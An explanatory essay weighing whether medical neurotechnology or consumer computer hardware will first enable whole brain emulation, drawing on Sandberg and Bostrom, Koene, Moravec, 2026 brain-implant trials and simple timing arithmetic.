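# Medicine or computer hardware: which would be ready first for brain emulation, and what the order means for timing

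## What a brain emulation needs, and why the order matters

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce the brain's causal workings and so to behave as that brain would. Popular accounts call the idea "mind uploading". Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other animal. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the roadmap that later work still starts from. It followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The basic method is to take a brain, scan its structure in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware.

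Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A field that small depends on tools that other people, chiefly doctors, health researchers and chip makers, develop for other purposes. Whether medicine or computer hardware is ready first affects when emulation could arrive, how much warning comes before it, and how fast things change afterwards.

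### Emulation and simulation

A simulation of a system gives the right outputs. An emulation gives the right outputs because it goes through the same internal steps. Sandberg and Bostrom make this precise. Suppose a brain has a state x, which changes from moment to moment by some rule f, given the inputs I, and which produces outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding, because small differences in a chaotic system grow until the outputs diverge, and even three neurons can form a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring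 only that the model's error be smaller than the noise a brain already functions with.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, so many different inner states would fit the same text.

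The same caution applies to projects with similar-sounding names. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Training brings a model closer to the recorded data, but neither that nor the name "digital twin" establishes that the model works internally as a brain does.

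Brains are poorly understood, but advocates of emulation argue that one can copy a thing without understanding it. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program achieves its results. In the brain's case, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to each other). If each unit in the model responds as the real one does, and the units connect as the real ones do, the larger behaviour should follow. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic activity across many neurons. If such rhythms matter for thought and arise from properties of single cells, a correct model of the cells will produce the rhythms, even if nobody programmed them in. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that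 some understanding of function is necessary, since researchers must know which data to collect and how to tell whether the result works.

The argument assumes scale separation, meaning that at some level of size, the finer detail below stops affecting what happens above. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following every atom, for example, but turbulent fluid has no such separation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence in this way. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions. This makes it risky to average over groups of neurons, though it doesn't show how much detail below the single neuron a model needs.

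The usual counterexample to the porting argument is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists have long had its wiring diagram, yet nobody has managed to emulate it. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information. This refutes the crudest version of the argument, which relies on the wiring diagram alone. It is a much weaker objection to Hanson's version, which also requires a good model of each unit, and Deng's own remedy is to add more local detail, namely the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

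### Three requirements and a choice of detail

An emulation needs scanning, modelling and computing. Scanning means measuring a brain's structure, and where necessary its chemistry, finely enough to build a model from it. Modelling means turning those measurements into equations and parameters. This involves tracing which neuron connects to which, identifying cell types, estimating the strength of each synapse, and supplying rules for how all of these change over time. Computing means running the model, which takes enough memory, processor speed and internal bandwidth. A long-running human emulation also needs a body and surroundings, virtual or robotic, since people cut off from sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

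Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work a little differently, listing the recording of brain activity as a separate capability. A scan of dead tissue shows where the connections are but reveals little about how strongly a given cell responds. Recordings from living neurons supply that information and later serve as a check on the finished model. Recording therefore mostly affects when modelling succeeds, which matters here because medical implants contribute through recording.

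No requirement can fully replace another. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even a perfect scan of a particular brain's wiring is useless without rules to run it, and vice versa.

How hard each requirement is to meet depends on how much detail the copy must include. The table condenses an eleven-level scale of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from the neuroscientist John Fiala.

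| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Information processing in the abstract, or whole brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity in groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons, the moments at which they fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels (the pores that carry electrical signals) in each part of a neuron |
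| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling chemicals and products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene activity, and the state and position of protein complexes |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, and finally quantum interactions |

Answers to an informal poll at the Oxford workshop centred on levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Jeffrey Brown, another McGovern Institute researcher, finds no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. Schons says no existing model has all of these.

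Each level further down the table requires much more computing but less understanding, because basic mechanics is better understood than the function of a brain region. In principle, a researcher can simulate a synapse's chemistry without knowing its overall effect, so cheap computing might make up for some missing brain science. But a chemical model needs chemical data, and electron microscopes, the standard instruments for mapping synapses, reveal very little chemistry.

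### A preserved brain or a living patient

There are two main proposals for getting a person's brain into a computer, and they ask very different things of medicine.

Destructive scanning starts after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each one. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain and leaves only the data. It requires good preservation and many microscopes, but no surgeons and no devices that can survive inside a body.

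Gradual replacement takes place while the person is alive. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes the best-known version in *Mind Uploading*: a tiny machine attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to imitate it, replaces it, and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, starts from neural prostheses, existing medical devices that take over or support a function of the nervous system. He asks what happens as they cover more of the brain and copy it in finer detail. At the limit, they amount to a whole brain emulation, and Koene calls the process a "medical procedure". Mind Matters (2018) reports that he hopes to begin with small regions such as the hippocampus, which has a role in learning and memory.

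Chalmers notes a widespread view that destructive scanning will be feasible first, and Sandberg and Bostrom explain why. A system for gradual replacement must measure everything a scanner measures, but in living, changing tissue, and connect to that tissue at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre without disturbing it. Anyone with such technology could use it to take apart and scan a dead brain, which is easier. This argument seems right about difficulty, but it leaves out who would pay. A patient with a damaged hippocampus has a reason to want a replacement part long before anyone has a reason to want a whole artificial brain, and each part could recover its cost as a treatment.

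However, a replacement part that exchanges the right signals with its neighbours may satisfy the patient and the surgeon while working quite differently inside. By the definitions above, it simulates the tissue it replaced, and a brain made wholly of such parts might not be an emulation. Any information stored in the lost tissue would also be gone unless someone had copied it.

### The latest of three dates

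Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a probability model of when emulation might come, uses a simple rule for the earliest possible date. Emulation becomes feasible when computing, scanning and the necessary neuroscience have all arrived:

T = max(T computing, T scanning, T modelling)

T computing is the date when some project can afford enough computing, which may be well after a machine that powerful first becomes possible. The last requirement to be met sets the date for brain emulation. The dates below are invented to illustrate this.

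| Case | Computing | Scanning | Modelling | Earliest emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2040 | 2050 | 2065 | 2065 |
| Computing ten years sooner | 2030 | 2050 | 2065 | 2065 |
| Modelling ten years sooner | 2040 | 2050 | 2055 | 2055 |
| Modelling twenty-five years sooner | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |

If chips were ready ten years sooner, emulation would not arrive any sooner, because the other requirements would still be unmet. If modelling were ready ten years sooner, emulation would arrive ten years sooner too. But if modelling were ready twenty-five years sooner, emulation would arrive only fifteen years sooner, because scanning would then be the last requirement. Alstott (2014) concludes in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that researchers who want to change the date should work on the bottleneck. He adds that the bottleneck may not be obvious, because most forecasts consider only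 a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on.

The rule assumes that the other two dates stay fixed when one moves, but in practice the dates affect each other. Faster computers let neuroscientists run and test larger models, which may bring modelling forward. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that slow progress in one area may reduce demand and funding for the rest. The second row of the table is therefore correct if chips do nothing for brain science, and too pessimistic if they help.

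The medicine-first view is that efforts to treat the brain through implants, recording and repair will come first and provide most of the knowledge needed for emulation. Emulation would then follow once computers and sensors are good enough.

The hardware-first view is that computers built for consumer goods and robots will be fast enough to run a brain emulation before anyone can measure and model a brain. Progress in brain science would then determine when emulation becomes possible.

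These labels describe two tendencies, and the people who come closest to them were not answering each other. Koene (2014), in *Advances toward substrate-independent minds*, places neural interfaces, prostheses and emulation along a single path. Hanson imagines a world that has hardware equal to the brain before it has a good enough model of the brain's small units. Both views allow for scanning to be the last requirement met, so slow progress in scanning would not show which is right. They differ on whether computing or modelling will be ready first.

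### What counts as medicine

The word "medicine" can refer to at least three activities, and the medicine-first view is much stronger on some readings than on others.

In its narrowest sense, medicine here means clinical devices: implants that restore hearing or movement, electrodes that record from patients, and perhaps one day a replacement hippocampus. Gradual replacement cannot happen without such devices, and their recordings are also relevant to modelling. Sandberg and Bostrom observed in 2008 that most interest in neural interfaces came from helping people with disabilities. They doubted that enhancing healthy people would drive the field until prostheses were cheap, safe and very effective.

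Health funders also pay for much basic brain research that isn't aimed at a particular device or patient. The Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, published a study in 2023 of what it would take to map every connection in a mouse brain, as Schons recounts. Such work directly advances scanning and modelling. But if it counts as medicine, the medicine-first view could become true by definition, because even if the hardware is ready first, somebody has to finish the brain science, and a health funder may well be paying. The view is worth testing only if it means that clinical work leads, or that medical research completes its share before the computers are ready.

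People who hope to be emulated also need to stay alive, or have their brains kept intact, until the technology exists. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) treats freezing brains, augmenting living ones and uploading as separate possibilities, but preservation can naturally be combined with destructive scanning. Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* describes a prize that reserved three quarters of its money for preserving a large animal's brain by a method hospitals or hospices could use on people immediately after clinical death. According to Fortune (2018), the foundation behind the prize awarded money in 2016 to a team that had preserved a rabbit's brain. The same article reports that Nectome, a company that offered to preserve brains for later uploading by a process its founders called "100% fatal", had received nearly $1 million from the US National Institutes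 of Health.

Better preservation helps scanning, since every destructive scan begins with well-kept tissue. Otherwise it has little effect on the three dates and mainly affects who could still be scanned when they arrive. Sceptics doubt even that benefit. Michael Hendricks, a McGill University neuroscientist quoted in Fortune, dismissed the hope of reviving or simulating anyone from the frozen tissue that cryonics companies store. A preserved brain can wait decades for the last requirement to be met, but only if preservation has kept the level of detail an emulation needs, and nobody yet knows what level that is.

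## The case that medicine leads and emulation follows

The medicine-first view rests largely on an argument about money. Forste (1996) made it in *soft incremental uploads*, a message to the Transhuman Mailing List, an early internet forum. A small stroke can destroy a patch of brain and leave someone unable to find words. Forste imagined chips that learn to do what the lost patch did, and expected health care demand to bring them heavy funding. Engineers would then use the same technology to extend healthy brains. As the artificial side became larger and faster than the biological side, more of the person's thinking would move there, until little depended on the original tissue. In a later message, Forste saw practically no economic pressure for sudden uploading outside the cryonics community.

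Koene lays out the same idea as a series of medical steps from prostheses to emulation. Surgeons already implant cochlear devices, which restore some hearing, and deep brain stimulators, which treat movement disorders with electrical pulses. Koene expected prostheses for whole specialised brain regions to come next.

Others treat emulation as a branch of medicine. Cortese, in *Recurrent Functional Restoration & Indefinite Functional Perpetuation Of The Central Nervous System*, classes gradual uploading with regenerative medicine, alongside tissue engineering and cell replacement. Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* sets out the order of events most plainly. An era of biotechnology would come first. From about 2030, a date openly offered as a guess, people would use abundant computing and molecular manufacturing to reverse-engineer the brain and begin replacing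 its biology piece by piece.

The replacement parts could be as small as ion channels. Chemists have been building artificial ones since the 1970s and have made them work in biological membranes. Cortese (2013), in *Intimations of Imitations*, proposes fitting such parts into living neurons on a fixed schedule, before the originals wear out, so that nobody has to detect which ones are failing. In its purely chemical form, this "cellular prosthesis" would need no scan or computer, since every neuron would keep its place and its connections. But for the same reason it wouldn't produce a computer model, so it could keep a brain going indefinitely without meeting any of the three requirements for emulation.

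Chalmers leaves open whether surgeons would replace single neurons or whole areas at a time, and whether the process would take hours or years. The new circuits might sit in the skull or in an outside computer that exchanges signals with the brain. With an outside computer, only the interface has to fit inside the head.

*A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate* (Bamford, 2012) sorts the proposed routes by whether the artificial system runs alongside the living brain ("on-line") or is built later from data already collected ("off-line"). It also sorts them by whether the work starts from small components or from the person's overall behaviour.

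| | Start from components | Start from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Off-line | Scan a brain and rebuild it in a computer | Collect records of a person's life and tune a generic artificial mind to match |
| On-line | Replace the brain part by part | Couple a person closely to a humanlike robot until the two identify as one individual |

Bamford offers the robot only as a thought experiment. For timing, the main difference between the two rows is that preserved brains and stored records can be kept until the technology is ready, while gradual replacement allows no such delay, because the electrodes, models, chips and surgery must all work together in one living patient.

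Even Koene agrees that destructive scanning probably requires the fewest advances in instruments, so the case for the medical route depends on demand for the products it yields along the way.

### From a patient to a replacement part

The route from medicine to emulation begins when a disabled patient creates demand for an implant and regulators permit a trial. The implant records from the patient's brain, researchers use the recordings to model the damaged part, and the model takes over that part's work.

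There is good evidence for the first step. The surgeon William House implanted the first wearable cochlear device in 1961, and by 2006, on Koene's figures, about 100,000 people had received one. Forste's main opponent on the mailing list, Leitl (1996), thought that health systems short of money would sooner declare stroke patients incurable than pay for brain chips. Hearing implants avoided this problem, but they serve a large market with a fairly standard product. Sandberg, in the same exchange, observed that treatments for rare conditions stay expensive because their prices fall more slowly, and a chip for one particular patch of damaged cortex might have few buyers. IEET's *The Death of Death* reserves brain prostheses for damage that doctors can't repair or regrow with stem cells, so better regeneration could also reduce demand.

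The field has advanced most on the second step in 2026. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may try one in people. Companies usually begin with an early feasibility study in a few patients, then run a pivotal trial, which must supply the evidence of safety and benefit for a marketing application. In June 2026, Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, described the more advanced companies as moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials.

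Neuralink announced in late November that it had FDA approval to launch LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the US. People with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, may be eligible. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how large or long the trial would be, and that the implant remains investigational. It lets paralysed people operate a computer but doesn't restore movement or natural speech.

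Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported in June that Synchron was preparing its own pivotal trial for this year. The company had raised $345 million by 12 November, when it paused enrolment in a three-country trial of its second-generation device. The problem was with the lead, the wire that joins the electrodes to the electronics elsewhere in the body. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on WIRED, adds that the FDA had not asked for the pause and that no safety problem had been found.

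This year a third company, Paradromics, began human trials of an implant that turns intended speech into digital communication. Participants previously had to live within four hours' drive of a trial site, but in October the FDA let the company recruit across the United States.

| Device | Position | People implanted | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Flexible threads in the brain | More than 30 | Pivotal trial approved, results years off |
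| Synchron Stentrode | Inside a blood vessel | 10 with the first generation | Second-generation enrolment paused |
| Paradromics Connexus | Fully implanted, records single neurons | First patients in 2026 | Early feasibility study |

Forste's prediction that medical hardware would find further uses has some support too. Alexander reports that a stroke patient used an implant from the German company CorTec, intended to help restore movement, to control a computer as well. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first time one device has served both purposes in the same person.

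### What the implants record

These devices differ greatly in the detail they capture. A surgeon can implant a Stentrode in the brain through the jugular vein, without opening the skull, and one patient has kept the device for more than five years. But its electrodes pick up signals through the wall of a blood vessel. Huxiu reports an average signal bandwidth of 233 hertz, stable over twelve months. A spike, the pulse a neuron uses to signal, lasts about a thousandth of a second, too brief to show up at that bandwidth. Stentrode recordings therefore show the activity of groups of neurons. Most participants in the Oxford workshop's poll thought an emulation must track individual neurons or something finer.

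Electrodes placed in brain tissue can pick out single neurons, but every thread pushed into the cortex displaces some of it, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out. Neuralink's patent, issued in November, covers a different design that is not yet a product. Neurons are grown outside the body, laid on the surface of the brain and left to grow into it. A camera or electrodes can read these neurons, and light can stimulate them.

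Implants also lose signal as they age, which is a problem for a prosthesis that must record and stimulate for the rest of a patient's life. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017), from the neurology department of Thomas Jefferson University, calls the loss "apparently inevitable" with existing microelectrodes. It adds that electrical stimulation is less precise than recording because current spreads to neighbouring cells.

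Companies also have limited commercial reason to record whole brains. The same paper takes seven neurons as enough to decode something useful from a patch of cortex, so a company can let users move a cursor by recording far fewer neurons than emulation would require. Speech takes more data, so manufacturers still have reason to add channels, but none of the treatments in the table requires recording every neuron in a region.

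### From recordings to a working part

An implant that moves a cursor contains a model of what the patient is trying to do. Replacing damaged brain tissue requires a model of what the tissue does, and the best-known attempts have focused on memory.

Signals in the hippocampus pass from area CA3 to area CA1. In a 2011 experiment that Bamford describes, Theodore Berger's group recorded spikes from a small sample of CA3 neurons in rats and fitted equations to the normal relationship between the two areas. The researchers then blocked the pathway with a drug, which on its own would have stopped a rat from doing a memory task. Their device calculated the missing output in real time and delivered it to CA1 as electrical stimulation, and the rat could do the task again.

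In the same year, a second team, with Bamford among its collaborators, bypassed a small circuit in the cerebellum. The team fed recordings from two areas that send signals to the cerebellum into a model of how the cerebellum learns, and used the model's output to stimulate the nucleus that controls the face. The new memory formed in the machine, and the anaesthetised rat acquired a response timed to within tens of milliseconds, which it could not otherwise have learned under anaesthesia.

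Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a human version of the hippocampal work in 2018. Their patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus for diagnosis. The team fitted a model to each patient's own recordings and used it to choose patterns of stimulation, and scores on memory tests rose by roughly a third. The stimulation assisted each patient's hippocampus but did not replace it. In a 2006 lecture, Koene had relayed Berger's expectation that human trials could begin as early as 2010.

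The hippocampal experiments are a doubtful guide to treating strokes because the researchers fitted their equations while the tissue still worked. A stroke patient arrives after the tissue has died, when there is no normal activity left to record. Doctors could start recording early in a slow disease such as dementia. Otherwise they would have to use a general model based on other people's brains. Koene compares general prostheses to a wooden leg made in one standard length. A standard part may do for a cochlea, but it would lack the adaptations a musician's motor cortex has developed over years of practice.

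Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, says researchers should run a model of the brain region, compare its output with recordings from the original tissue, and adjust the parameters until the discrepancies disappear, and only then consider a prosthesis. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise want functional tests to determine how faithful a model has to be. Both procedures assume that data from the original tissue exist.

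*Connecting the Brain to Itself* makes what is probably the most direct argument that clinical trials could deliver an emulation. Suppose a stroke has cut the link between a patient's motor cortex and the cortex that handles touch. Surgeons implant electrodes in both areas and connect them to an external model of the two areas with the link intact. Signals then travel from the real motor cortex to the modelled one, on to the modelled touch area, and back into the brain. Clinicians try one model design after another and keep whatever improves the patient's perception and movement, so treating the patient also tests the models against a living brain.

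However, such a process selects models that help the patient, and may produce a very useful simulation. The paper accepts this for digital models, which it values mainly for their flexibility and not for "their fidelity of mimicry".

### Heat, power and speed

A prosthesis must also run as fast as the brain tissue around it, and would be useless at a hundredth of normal speed. A model made by scanning a preserved brain can run that slowly and still show whether it works. *Connecting the Brain to Itself* cites a model of 22 million neurons that took a supercomputer over an hour to simulate one second of activity, more than 3,600 times slower than real time. That machine is long out of date, but the need to run in real time still makes the computing target harder to meet by the medical route than by destructive scanning.

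Leitl warned in 1996 that chips dense enough to replace a useful amount of brain tissue would heat the tissue around them, and he doubted that chips of the day could take over more than the brain's smallest tasks. In 2012, Bamford still listed the volume and power needs of a synthetic replacement as open questions. Chalmers's outside computer would keep most of the heat out of the skull, but the connection would have to carry a lot of data. If it transmitted only a count of each neuron's spikes every 50 milliseconds, at four bits a count, it would carry roughly 40 million bits a second for 500,000 neurons, which is within reach of ordinary wireless equipment. All 86 billion neurons in a human brain would require about 7 trillion bits a second, not counting data sent back.

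### Counting up to 86 billion

The most obvious objection to the medical route is the distance from present implants to a whole brain. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at the same time had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If the trend continues, the time needed to go from N₀ neurons to N is

years = doubling time × log₂(N / N₀)

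Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, so 1,000 neurons is a reasonable starting point. The table shows how long it would take to reach three targets at the historical rate and at a much faster rate of one doubling every two years.

| Neurons recorded at once | Doublings from 1,000 | Years at seven per doubling | Years at two per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 9.0 | 63 | 18 |
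| 860 million (1% of the brain) | 19.7 | 138 | 39 |
| 86 billion (the whole brain) | 26.4 | 185 | 53 |

Counting from 2026, the last row gives a date of about 2211 or about 2079. The first row is the upper figure that *Connecting the Brain to Itself* proposes for linking a brain to an emulation. The paper gives a minimum of only 500 neurons and says that millions would probably be unnecessary.

An extrapolation over 26 doublings is a weak forecast, and progress could be faster or slower. It could be faster because investment on the present scale is new, and optical methods in laboratory animals already record far more neurons than electrodes do. Surgeons can also put several implants in one patient, and using ten instead of one saves 3.3 doublings, or 23 years at the historical rate. But the trend doesn't account for damage to the brain. Bamford expected substantial harm from inserting enough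 electrodes to sample even very sparsely from most areas of the brain. The trend also can't continue if the brain runs out of room for wires, so the later doublings would probably need a different kind of sensor, perhaps something like the grown neurons in Neuralink's patent.

### Whether inputs and outputs are enough

Supporters of gradual replacement reply to the arithmetic that a surgeon replacing a region needs to record only the signals that enter and leave it, not every neuron inside. The rat experiments succeeded with only a small sample of those signals. Koene's possible explanation is that brain functions depend on the activity of groups of neurons, and that changes to single elements don't matter as long as the group's response stays within its normal range.

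An artificial part needs relatively few connections to living tissue when it replaces a region at the edge of the nervous system. A cochlear implant, for example, stands in for the ear's sensory cells and delivers its signals to a single nerve. Replacing regions deeper in the brain would require more connections, because brain regions have far more connections with each other than the brain has with the body. Bamford expects the number of links between living and artificial parts to peak partway through gradual replacement, at a much higher level than at the start or end.

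If surgeons have replaced a fraction p of the brain, and neurons connect at random, then 2p(1 − p) of all connections cross between living and artificial tissue. That share is 2 per cent when p is 1 per cent, peaks at 50 per cent when half the brain is artificial, and then falls. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so about 50 trillion would cross at the peak. Real neurons connect mostly to near neighbours, so the number would be much smaller if surgeons replaced compact regions. Even so, the hardest stage comes in the middle, when the patient is half converted and can't easily go back.

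The other difficulty is memory. Recordings reveal a region's internal state only where it affects the region's output during the recording, so they can miss stored memories. Leitl made a similar complaint in 1996, that surgeons who cut out a wedge of brain don't know what was in it. Carder-Russell (1996) hoped to avoid the loss by replacing small portions slowly and letting the person get used to each one. This gives the remaining tissue time to adapt, and perhaps to take over some of the lost work, but it doesn't transfer the information stored in the old part to the new one. Bamford considers the transfer of existing memories perhaps the largest problem. Berger's group had fitted its model to the connection it replaced, but only for one experimental task, so it was unclear whether the model had captured anything particular to that animal.

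An experiment with lampreys shows the method's appeal and its weakness. Researchers kept a piece of lamprey nervous system alive in a dish and connected it to a small robot. They worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, then replaced the tissue with hardware running those equations. *Connecting the Brain to Itself* warns that equations obtained this way may fit the training conditions too closely and miss abilities the tissue would have shown under other conditions.

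So the reply works well for parts of the nervous system that do much the same job in everyone, but poorly for parts that store what one person has learned. Leitl, though sceptical, thought prostheses might be useful in the spinal cord, where he saw virtually no personal differences. The cortex is at the other extreme, and it holds most of what people hope to preserve through emulation. Medical demand won't necessarily lead to prostheses that preserve what a person has learned, since a patient facing disability or death may reasonably accept one that restores function but loses some memories. Koene argues for imperfect prostheses on these grounds, and as medicine the argument seems right.

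### A pace set by trials

If emulation does develop through medicine, trials and approvals will set its pace. The cochlear implant took 45 years to go from House's first patient to 100,000 users, and it replaces no part of the brain. *Connecting the Brain to Itself* counts about 180 distinct areas in the human cortex. At one new area per decade, the cortex alone would take 1,800 years, so the case for medicine depends on many areas advancing together on shared hardware. Hara Ra (1996) imagined similar hardware on the mailing list. Surgeons would grow a standard socket into the brain once, and owners would plug in ready-made neural networks as they liked. A regulator might then approve the socket once and treat later additions as smaller changes, though each new function would still need evidence from patients.

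The slow pace would at least make progress easy to follow. Devices that read out movement and speech would come first, then memory aids, then replacements for small, well-understood circuits, and much later replacements for parts of the cortex. Companies would have to recruit patients and apply to regulators for each device. Emulation would arrive gradually, which would give society time to adjust. Chalmers expects that most people will be persuaded that partly converted patients are still conscious when they have friends and relatives among them.

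None of this establishes whether medicine or computer hardware would be ready first, and the mailing-list exchange shows that this question is separate from whether medicine would lead to emulation. Forste, who argued for the medical route, expected suitable hardware to be ready by the time anyone understood the brain. Leitl, who thought the route a myth, believed neuroscience was advancing "in leaps and bounds" and called hardware the bottleneck. Sandberg agreed with Forste that hardware was advancing faster, estimating that processor power doubled every 18 months and medical knowledge every five years. Over a decade, processor power would grow about a hundredfold and medical knowledge fourfold. Leitl answered that processor figures overstated the machines' performance and that silicon would reach its limit at a clock speed of about two gigahertz.

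Medicine could also receive the most money and still not supply the missing knowledge. Deng, quoted by the McGovern Institute, considers work on a small worm the most promising path to emulation, but no patient needs that work for treatment. Current trials will show whether implants can last and help people with paralysis. A better test of the medicine-first view, which no trial has yet attempted, would be whether a patient can live for years with an artificial replacement for an inner region of the brain and still remember what that region had stored.

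## The case that computers built for other markets arrive first

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, describes an operation much like the gradual replacement that Chalmers later discussed, except that the computer is ready before the surgery starts. The patient lies beside a machine as powerful as a human brain, "lacking only a program to run". A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that reproduces the signals there, and lets the patient switch between the program and the living tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. The hard parts are the instruments and the knowledge of the brain.

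Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted the article from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected hardware for full intelligence to be widely available in under fifty years. He was mainly interested in intelligent robots and treated moving a human mind into a computer as a further use for the same machines. His forecasts are therefore for a computer that can do what a brain does by any method, which makes them an uncertain guide to emulation.

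### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing, and he took it from the retina, the layer of neurons at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and programmers had spent twenty years writing robot vision programs that do a similar job, picking out spots, lines and movement. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying about ten results a second, and a vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result:

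1,000,000 fibres × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

That was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain is much less certain. A brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are small. In 1989 Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used volume alone and arrived at 100 trillion. Neuron count alone would have given 1 trillion, so the same measurement of the retina supports estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

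In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg objected to Moravec's method because the retina is flat and highly optimised, with a fairly standard layout, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. Moravec replied that volume was still the best measure. Two small neurons take no more resources to build than one twice the size, so evolution should favour as much computing as possible in each unit of volume. He granted that the retina might do either more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, and that his figure could be wrong in either direction.

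Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, analysed positions at a speed equivalent to 3 trillion instructions a second on an ordinary computer. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction independently, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as reasonable.

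Sandberg's own rough estimate assumed that the cortex contains about 100 million columns, groups of around 100 neurons that each represent a single state. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are about 100 trillion links. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10,000 trillion instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec thought counting such events was a poor way to measure computation, because the final result matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

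Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second is a good one for building robots, but an emulation has to reproduce neural detail that the estimate leaves out. It allows about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, such a program would normally be a simulation rather than an emulation. An emulation that tracks individual neurons needs more computing, and published estimates of how much more vary enormously.

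### From sponsors to shoppers

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back over thirty years of his own forecasts. The table combines that account with the two articles.

| When | Basis of the estimate | Instructions per second | Machine he had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, in ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
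| Late 1970s | The same | 1 trillion | A supercomputer in about twenty years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1989 | Retina, compromise factor | 10 trillion | A supercomputer in a little over twenty years, a personal computer in forty |
| 1998 | Retina, volume | 100 trillion | A home computer before 2030 |

The early forecasts depended on a sponsor, but none appeared. By the mid-1980s Moravec doubted that anyone would buy even one supercomputer for artificial intelligence (AI). In 1998 he explained that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. A humanlike machine would make economic sense only when its "brain" cost about $1,000. From then on he based his dates on the falling price of computing, which had dropped a thousandfold every twenty years and was dropping faster by the 1990s.

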